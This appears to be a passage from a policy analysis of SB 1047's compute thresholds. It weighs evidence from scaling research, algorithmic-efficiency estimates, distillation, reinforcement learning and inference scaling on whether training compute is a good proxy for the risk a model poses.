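How much a dangerous capability raises the chance of critical harm depends largely on things outside the model that training compute doesn't measure, such as the number of attackers and the strength of defenses. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 percent to 5 percent. If ten people make an attempt each year, the model adds 0.4 expected attacks a year. A more capable model might raise the chance to 10 percent, but if only one person a year tries, it adds just 0.09. Defenses that halved every attacker's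 chance of success would halve both figures.

Heim and Koessler list the main outside factors: how many malicious people there are and what they can do, how well society can withstand an attack, and whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The last could reverse the expected relationship. A more capable model might reduce the damage from cyberattacks if defenders used it to find and repair flaws before criminals did. Greater capability could also raise or lower the risk from accidents, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but people rely on it for more important work. Heim and Koessler think nobody can yet say which effect is larger.

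Models trained with the same compute can also differ in their safeguards. Two may have the same knowledge, while only one has learned to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

SB 1047 left all this to the assessments it required from developers of covered models, so compute only needed to signal that a model might have dangerous capabilities. The link between compute and capability is therefore by far the most important part of the chain, and critics focused their attacks on it.

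### Hooker's case against the numbers

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that policymakers who rely on compute thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict what models will be able to do at a given scale. To justify a threshold, she wrote, a government would have to know roughly where particular dangers begin, and researchers have a poor record of predicting this. Scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss. Even for loss, other researchers have had trouble reproducing some results, and many of the fitted curves are based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker acknowledged that some skills are more predictable than others, such as code generation, which had improved fairly regularly over ten orders of magnitude of compute.

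Hooker also pointed out that no policy had explained why it used 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. This was true of SB 1047, which took its number from Biden's executive order. The order's one specialized threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, also seemed doubtful. She noted that one such model had exceeded it sixfold without appearing any riskier than earlier ones.

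Her most striking evidence is that small models often beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of downloadable models, the best score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

Parameters exaggerate this gap, because training compute also depends on how much text a model reads. A common estimate is

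training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained the small Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Llama, the better model, therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had only about 1/22 as many parameters. A threshold of 10^24 operations would still have covered only the weaker model. Llama 3 came out about seven months after Falcon, so part of its advantage reflects general progress in training methods.

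Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy, citing Hooker, but they argue that she holds thresholds to a standard they don't need to meet. A threshold that only selects models for closer examination doesn't have to predict which abilities appear at 10^26 operations. Models above it only need to be more likely to be dangerous than models below it, because each selected model is then examined to determine what it can do. They would attach only modest requirements to a crude measure and save the costly ones for measures that track risk more closely. They add that a developer using a given method cannot cut training compute without making the model less capable.

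This answers the complaint about prediction well for models above the threshold, but not for models below it, which are never examined. A correlation also doesn't determine where to put the threshold, and Heim and Koessler themselves describe the uncertainty about that as high. Their defense works best if the most dangerous models of any period are also among those trained with the most compute. Hooker's leaderboard comparisons don't settle whether that is true, because they mostly involve models well behind the frontier.

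### How well compute has predicted capability

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, come closer to settling this question. They collected the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated the shares of the difference in scores that came from compute, release period, developer, and factors specific to each model.

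Among models from the same developer and period, ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model from 50 percent correct to 69 percent. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Among models from the major developers, it explained 45 percent.

At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attributed 77 percent of the score to compute for the best model from the first part of their period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best model from the last part. Through early 2025, then, a developer that wanted the highest score needed an enormous training run, which supports Heim and Koessler on the point that matters most to them. A threshold just above the compute used for existing models would probably have caught the next model to set a record on such a test.

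Training compute would have been a much less reliable signal for models behind the leader. Mertens and colleagues compared models after allowing for compute, developer and period, and found that those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. If the same spread applied near SB 1047's threshold, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with just over 10^26, but only the larger model could have been covered. The spread is probably narrower among the very largest models, because companies have less room to experiment when each run is expensive.

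Training compute is even less reliable for comparing models from different periods. By late 2024, developers needed on average about 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score than in early 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses another method and finds a median reduction of around tenfold a year, but its estimates range from twofold to 400-fold and it calls the method "quite unreliable".

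MMLU-Pro measures broad ability, but a critical harm might depend on a much narrower skill. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with difficult mathematics problems, compute still accounted for most of the best models' performance, about 73 percent by the end of the period, but the gap in efficiency between otherwise comparable models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers deliberately trained their models for mathematics. If a developer concentrated on virology or hacking in the same way, and the gap were as wide, a model trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations could match the dangerous skill of a covered model trained with two hundred times as much compute.

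## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute that a capability needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. A developer who needed 10^26 operations for a capability in 2024 might later get it with a much smaller run, which SB 1047 would not have covered. How much this matters depends on how fast efficiency improves and who benefits first.

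### Where the savings come from

Some savings come from the model's architecture, the way its calculations are arranged. The biggest change of the past decade was the move from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory, to transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens directly. A newer design, mixture of experts, splits the model into parts and sends each token through only a few of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), drawing on earlier research, estimates that mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by about half.

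Better data also lowers the compute that a capability needs, because training on a token of spam takes as many operations as training on a token from a good textbook. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how public training data changed. OpenWebText, from 2019, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, started with scrapes of the whole web and used much cleverer filters, such as a separate program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

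Developers can also use the same amount of compute to train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and others recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Two years later Hoffmann and others found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the newer advice reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels.

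Some improvements shorten a training run without reducing the number of operations it uses. One is FlashAttention, a way of organizing calculations on a chip. Under SB 1047, it would have lowered a run's cost but not its operation count, which the law compared with a threshold of 10^26. Falling prices for using models are also weak evidence that training needs less compute. A company can cut its prices by renting cheaper chips or offering a smaller model, and it may have used extra training compute to make the smaller model good.

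### Effective compute and the erosion of 10^26

Researchers combine compute and efficiency in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

If today's methods need a fifth of the operations that 2024 methods needed, the efficiency gain is 5. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations using today's methods would then have an effective compute of 10^26, with 2024 as the base year.

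Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months. For a capability that took 10^26 operations in mid-2024,

compute needed after t months = 10^26 × (1/2)^(t ÷ 9)

After 24 months, the capability needs about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and after 30 months, at the end of 2026, it needs about 10^25. A developer could then train a model as capable as a covered one with a tenth of the operations that SB 1047 required for coverage. If the original model could have caused a critical harm, the new one could have too, but the bill would have covered only the original.

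*Training Compute Thresholds* calls effective compute a better proxy for risk than training compute, but much harder to measure. Until the legislature deleted it in June 2024, SB 1047 had a performance clause that amounted to a threshold of roughly 10^26 operations of effective compute, with 2024 as the base year. To apply such a threshold without testing each model, a regulator would have to know how much algorithmic efficiency had improved since the base year, and estimates of that improvement differ enormously.

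### How fast the need falls

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The paper fitted scaling laws to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. These laws separated the effect of larger models from the effect of better methods. Growth in compute contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did.

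Later estimates are mostly higher and far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several. A recalculation of the 2024 result with newer data gives a threefold reduction a year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also found a threefold reduction, with an interval from twofold to 40-fold. Scher (2025) found a median of 16-fold. The essay's own best guess, which includes training after the initial run, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

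The simpler method behind these numbers takes a level of capability, finds the models that reached it, and measures how quickly their training compute fell. Usually only a handful of models are suitable, because developers keep training compute private and benchmarks go out of date. Comparing just two models can give an absurd rate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

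The statistical models have a different weakness. They often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but developers with more compute may also have better methods. Whitfill argues that this could badly distort the results. According to an Epoch AI essay by a co-author of one of the affected estimates, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of that estimate.

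Patel and Han avoided some of these problems by running an experiment. They combined public training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so multiplying them gives about a 44-fold reduction over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is much slower than Epoch AI's guess, although the experiment covered only pretraining with public methods.

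The table applies each rate to a capability that took 10^26 operations in mid-2024.

| Estimate | Reduction per year | Compute needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 2 × 10^25 |
| Halving every nine months (worked example) | 2.5-fold | 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 7 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3 × 10^23 |
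| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 6 × 10^21 |

The central estimates in the table all imply that the compute needed for the capability has fallen at least roughly fivefold in two and a half years, to well below SB 1047's threshold. A slow decline can't be ruled out, though, because the error bars that Epoch AI collected reach down to 1.1-fold a year. At that rate, the capability would still need about 8 × 10^25 operations.

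The high-end estimate of tenfold a year is more doubtful. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Epoch AI's essay argues that this is hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. Better data could explain part of the difference, and some of the rest may be an artifact of scale.

### Gains that grow with scale

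Gundlach and colleagues tested whether new methods help large training runs more than small ones. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and found that most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Then they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

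Extending these curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives an estimated 352-fold saving from the move to transformers. Multiplied by 3.7 for dividing the compute budget better and 2.6 for everything else, the total saving since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. At 10^16 operations, a tiny run by modern standards, the total might be only 20-fold. These are bold extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

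If Gundlach and colleagues are right, historical rates of efficiency improvement overstate how fast SB 1047's threshold would erode. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows as developers build larger models, even without new algorithms. But a developer who needed 10^26 operations with a transformer in 2024 would still need 10^26 with the same transformer in 2026. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

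The distortion is smaller if researchers compare new methods with last year's instead of with those from 2012. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. If the company had kept the 2026 run at 10^25 operations, its 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

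The smaller figure is more relevant to a fixed threshold, which becomes less effective when someone reproduces an old capability with less compute. Over 30 months, a yearly gain of 3.3-fold would reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to about 5 × 10^24, and a gain of 2.5-fold would reduce it to about 10^25. Scale-dependence could therefore make the reduction about 10-fold instead of 20-fold in this example.

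### What OpenAI's loss record adds

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. If methods suddenly improved that much, estimates of algorithmic progress based on data up to 2025 may be too low for the years when SB 1047 would have been in force.

A fall in loss corresponds roughly to an increase in effective compute. On the simple curve from the previous section, with α at −0.05, a fall from 0.90 to 0.878 (one year at the old pace) equals 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 (one year at the new pace) equals 45 times as much. With α at −0.1, the figures are 1.3 and 6.7. The acceleration is large either way, but its size in effective compute depends heavily on a curve that outsiders don't know.

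Effective compute also combines larger training runs with better methods, and only better methods weaken a compute threshold. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that both contributed to the jump. In gw's account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used computing power it already had for larger runs. Mowshowitz likewise notes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. This explanation seems plausible, and it would mean that the jump was partly a one-time catch-up.

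The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, says that two broader capability indexes show no similar break. METR tentatively attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. The loss record is therefore good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but a weak basis for estimating the rate of erosion.

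Pachocki published the record partly to propose loss as a basis for shared safety standards. A limit on loss has one advantage over a compute threshold, because a developer who reaches the same loss with fewer operations still reaches the limit. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's warning that such a limit would encourage developers to get more capability from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

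### Ball's dilemma

In April 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the Senate, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argued against fixed thresholds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His argument starts from the fact that compute is a cost. The Dodd-Frank Act regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, would rather pay for less compute if they could get the same results, and regulation above a threshold gives them another reason to use less.

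Ball expected developers across the industry to pursue greater efficiency. Startups, universities and Chinese companies under US export controls have to make the most of limited compute, while the largest companies can save millions of dollars from tiny improvements. The largest companies keep many of their methods secret, but their employees know them and the knowledge spreads. Cheaper computing also lets more companies afford large training runs.

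He thought a government had two bad options. It could keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, but then it would regulate only a few big companies that already test their models, while smaller companies soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. Or it could leave the threshold at about 10^26, and much of the industry would eventually exceed it. He preferred to stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation, though he was willing to keep them for reporting.

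A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones at the same time. In 2026, a developer with excellent methods might train a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 operations, while one with poor methods might use 3 × 10^26 to train a harmless model. SB 1047 would have missed the dangerous model and, if the harmless one cost enough to train, covered that one instead. The cost threshold would at least have limited how many small companies the bill covered.

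Ball's main example is weaker than it looks. He points out that a year after the original GPT-4, Cohere released a model that outperformed it with about 1/18 as many parameters. As with Falcon and Llama, the difference in parameters may exaggerate the difference in training compute. The incentive argument is also incomplete, because a company that doubles its efficiency can train either the same model with half the operations or a better model with as many as before. A company competing to have the best model has good reason to choose the better model.

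*Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency also improved rapidly.

### Do new dangers still appear first in the largest runs?

Defenders of thresholds can reply that efficiency gains help the largest developers too. If the leading developer's compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, its effective compute grows twelvefold, while that of a small developer with a constant budget grows only threefold. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should then appear first in the largest training runs, where the bill would have required tests.

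The scaling experiments strengthen this reply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that larger developers gain more from new algorithms, and that some of the best ideas may look unimpressive in small tests, so developers without much compute may overlook them. But Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Data was also the larger source of savings in their experiment.

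Even if the largest runs come first, others can follow. Suppose a capability first appears in a run of F operations, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year. The time until someone could reproduce it with 10^26 operations is

delay in years = log(F ÷ 10^26) ÷ log(g)

This assumes that the followers have access to equally good methods.

| First run with the capability | Delay at 2-fold a year | Delay if the need halves every nine months | Delay at 10-fold a year |
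|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 months | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 5 × 10^26 | 28 months | 21 months | 8 months |
| 10^27 | 40 months | 30 months | 12 months |

If a dangerous capability first appeared just above the threshold, the compute needed to reproduce it could fall below the threshold almost immediately. If it first appeared at 10^27 operations, reproducing it would probably require a covered training run for the next one to three years.

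Actual cases suggest that catching up can be faster than the nine-month halving rate implies. At that rate, a fivefold reduction in compute should take 21 months. Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B with a fifth of the compute after about seven months, and GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a similar reduction after about a month. Epoch AI also describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, possibly by learning from another model's outputs.

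These pairs are striking but not a representative sample, and they compare companies whose methods already differed. Epoch AI doubts that the GPT-5 case shows real progress over a single month. But the reason for the gap doesn't affect how the threshold applies. If one company needs 2 × 10^26 operations for a capability and another needs 4 × 10^25, the bill covers only the first company's model, whether the second company recently improved its methods or had always been more efficient.

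The GPT-5 case also weakens the claim that the largest run always comes first. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 two months earlier, the smaller run would have been first. The claim has better support from Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute explained most of the performance of the best models through early 2025.

Epoch AI's essay raises the possibility that soon after frontier models become able to help novices make biological weapons, novices might be able to train such models themselves. This would probably take longer than "soon" suggests. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $190 million. To bring that down to $190,000 through efficiency alone, the compute needed would have to fall a thousandfold, which would take seven and a half years if it halves every nine months, or three years if it falls tenfold a year.

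Well-funded companies and governments could reproduce the capability much sooner. Like the cheaper rival in the coalition's letter, a company that did so below the threshold would have had no duty under SB 1047 to test its model.

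## Capability gained through distillation, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers now get much of a model's capability outside pretraining, its main training run. They train it on a stronger model's outputs, reward it for solving problems, or let the finished model reason longer before answering. SB 1047 covered a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the compute threshold, so which models it covered depended on which of these operations counted as training.

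The California Legislature did not define "training" in SB 1047 or say how to add up the compute used in the stages of training. On an ordinary reading, the total includes every stage before release in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters. But some duties applied before a developer began to "initially train" a model, and a company might have argued that initial training meant pretraining alone. The bill's definition of fine-tuning weakens that argument because it applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. If a model was still below 10^26 operations, a later stage could not be fine-tuning in the bill's sense, and the natural alternative is that it counted as more training.

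### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model, often including the reasoning behind them. The student can learn methods that the teacher's developer used far more compute to obtain.

*DeepSearch* (2025) lists scores for several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the original scored 29 percent, and the version Alibaba tuned to follow instructions scored 36 percent. A version that other researchers improved with reinforcement learning scored 37 percent. The version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 49 percent.

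How much compute this takes depends on how far back one counts. Suppose the teacher writes 4 billion tokens of solutions and uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's model does. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and writing takes about 2. That gives:

- 3.6 × 10^19 operations to train a student with 1.5 billion parameters on the solutions;
- 3 × 10^20 for the teacher to write them;
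- 3.3 × 10^24 to pretrain the teacher's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the amount that DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

SB 1047 clearly counted the compute used to train the student model. It is less clear whether it counted the compute used to generate training data with the teacher model, because that step does not adjust the student. A recital of the EU AI Act, which explains how to read that law, counts synthetic data generation toward a model's training compute, but SB 1047 had no such wording. The teacher's pretraining almost certainly did not count, since it trained a different model. Including data generation would make the distillation stage's compute in this example about nine times as large, and including the teacher's pretraining would make it about 90,000 times as large.

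Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but does not answer the question of whether a student model's compute total should include its teacher's training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, meaning everything after pretraining and a short stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, included training on R1's outputs. It took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, under 0.2 percent. But according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so adding R1's total to V3's would count the same pretraining run twice.

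A student is also less likely to match its teacher in a real attack than its scores suggest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes heavily distilled models as more brittle and says they tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suggests that a model below some size probably can't be a strong general agent, however good the distillation.

If the teacher was a covered model, its developer would have had to test it for dangerous capabilities. The developer would also have had to plan for the possibility that someone would use the model to create "another covered model" in a dangerous way. But a student below the thresholds was not a covered model, nor was it a covered model derivative unless it began as a copy of a covered model.

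### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to Epoch AI. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

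Anthropic's figures show a similar pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

At first, these gains would barely have shown up even in a complete count of operations. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* illustrates this with OpenAI's o1 and its successor, o3. If reinforcement learning added 1 percent to o1's training compute, ten times as much for o3 would have added only 10 percent. For a model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 operations, the total would rise from 8.08 × 10^25 to 8.8 × 10^25, still below the compute threshold, while the model became much better at reasoning.

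The second stage has since grown. In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. Digital Applied reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85 percent of the total compute went into Cursor's own training and the rest into the base model, which came from another company, Moonshot AI.

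Further gains from reinforcement learning may require much more compute. Ord estimates that raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI replies that Ord's estimate rests on a few points read off OpenAI's charts, and that a better algorithm can considerably change how fast scores rise with compute. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one.

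SB 1047 would probably have counted the compute for a developer's own reinforcement learning, including the compute used to generate the model's attempts, because these operations are part of adjusting its parameters. It is less clear whether the compute used to score those attempts would have counted. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows European guidelines and counts 32 extra chips that ran a judge model throughout each reinforcement learning stage. SB 1047 had no rule for a judge, which is a separate model that is not trained in the process.

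Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation than pretraining, because chips sit idle more of the time. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, using the earlier example's chip at $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $280 million in pretraining and $560 million in reinforcement learning. For a developer that used a lot of reinforcement learning, the compute threshold, not the cost threshold, would therefore usually have determined whether a model was covered.

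### Inference compute

A trained model performs operations every time someone uses it. It can perform more of them, without any change to its parameters, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by trying a problem several times and choosing the best answer.

In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, and Ord finds a similar slope for several other models and benchmarks. The ability to use long reasoning comes partly from reinforcement learning. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. He found only a small improvement at the same length of reasoning, and most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer.

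SB 1047 would not have counted the compute used to answer users' questions, because answering them doesn't train the model. The developer of a covered model might still have had to consider longer reasoning when assessing what the model could do, but the developer of a model below the thresholds would have had no such duty.

### Ord's argument against training-compute thresholds

This gap is central to the argument of Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

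effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute. This is equivalent to increasing its training compute by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations. The table uses the same rule to find how much extra inference compute a smaller model needs to perform like one trained with 10^26 operations. The outer columns use the ends of the range from earlier research.

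| Training compute | Extra inference needed (weight 1) | Extra inference needed (weight 0.7) | Extra inference needed (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
| 10^25 | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 10^24 | 100-fold | 720-fold | 10,000-fold |

If a model trained with 10^26 operations could cause a critical harm without extra reasoning, a model trained with 10^25 might be able to do so with 27 times the usual inference compute, and SB 1047 would not have covered the second model. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, based on o3, might already outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 operations.

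Ord acknowledges that many methods stop improving beyond some amount of compute. A model as old as GPT-4 might get little benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. He expected this limit to rise, because OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. By November 2026 the limit had risen further. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving with compute well beyond the most they used on any one task in training, and thinks this makes dangerous capabilities much harder to evaluate.

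The benefit also varies by task and is greatest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. For critical harms, this suggests more concern about cyberattacks, where an attacker can quickly see whether code works, than about biological weapons, where checking may take laboratory work.

Cost is the other limit, because a developer pays for training once but somebody has to pay for inference with every use. Ord points out that this would make a stolen or freely downloadable model less useful to people who couldn't afford to run it. But an attacker may need only a few good answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the 720-fold increase in the table brings it to $7.20. A long autonomous cyberattack could require many thousands of such steps, so the expense might matter there. But if Epoch AI is right that the cost of reaching a given capability falls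 five- to tenfold a year, it would not matter for long. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

Covered models can also reason for longer, so the most capable models may still be above the threshold even when some below it have become dangerous. The same applies to gains in algorithmic efficiency.

### Is pretraining still the right thing to count?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining. They gave three reasons:

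- scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, so there was no empirical basis for using a combined total;
- fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model;
- developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at different companies, and measuring each version again would be extremely burdensome.

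For at least some developers, reinforcement learning is no longer a small share of training compute. It is still small for DeepSeek-V3, but it makes up half or more of the total for Grok 4 and Cursor's models, so a count that excludes it can't be defended on the ground that the omission is small.

Evidence about combined totals has also grown since 2024. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a single scaling law to pretraining and reinforcement learning, using small models trained on chess. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so the result may not hold for them. Estimates also conflict on how much an operation is worth in each stage. Epoch AI judged that, when reasoning methods were new, tripling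 post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's estimates imply that a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth only a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Adding the stages together treats their operations as equally valuable, which nobody has shown, but counting only pretraining gives reinforcement learning a weight of zero, which is even harder to justify.

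The practical objection to adding up compute across training stages still applies where many companies modify the same model. It is weak for a developer's own training before release, because the developer has the records and *Thomson* shows that a team can report compute stage by stage. Separating the stages may even become harder than adding up their compute. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests a method that mixes data from an earlier stage into reinforcement learning, and this method outperformed training in separate stages at the smallest and largest compute budgets tested.

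Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggested that regulators could lower a threshold by about an order of magnitude to allow for future improvements, which for SB 1047 would have meant a threshold of 10^25 operations. They also expected that post-training would rarely let a model match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. The tenfold saving from reasoning methods is about as large as their safety margin, and the gains from inference compute could exceed it.

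### Possible repairs

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after Newsom's veto, suggested counting reinforcement learning or even inference compute. Counting every training stage would be the simpler change. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning would then clearly exceed the compute threshold, with a total of 1.2 × 10^26. This rule would be difficult to apply because SB 1047 required a safety protocol before training began, and a developer might decide how much reinforcement learning to do only after seeing the pretrained model.

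A threshold of 10^26 operations would also leave out some very capable models, even if it counted all training compute. Anthropic says it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports the company's clarification that this includes reinforcement learning.

Counting inference compute would change what the law regulates. As Ord explains, training-compute thresholds identify dangerous models, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used a model. The same model could exceed the threshold for one customer but not another, and its developer could not know the total compute before release.

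Ord's alternative is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pretraining, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer bright lines. A regulator would have to define that kind of post-training, and the lower threshold would cover many harmless models, such as a small mathematics tutor. It would also have had almost no effect by itself in SB 1047, because the bill's $100 million cost threshold would still have excluded nearly all the models the lower compute threshold was meant to cover. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100s, 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic cost about $1.9 million.

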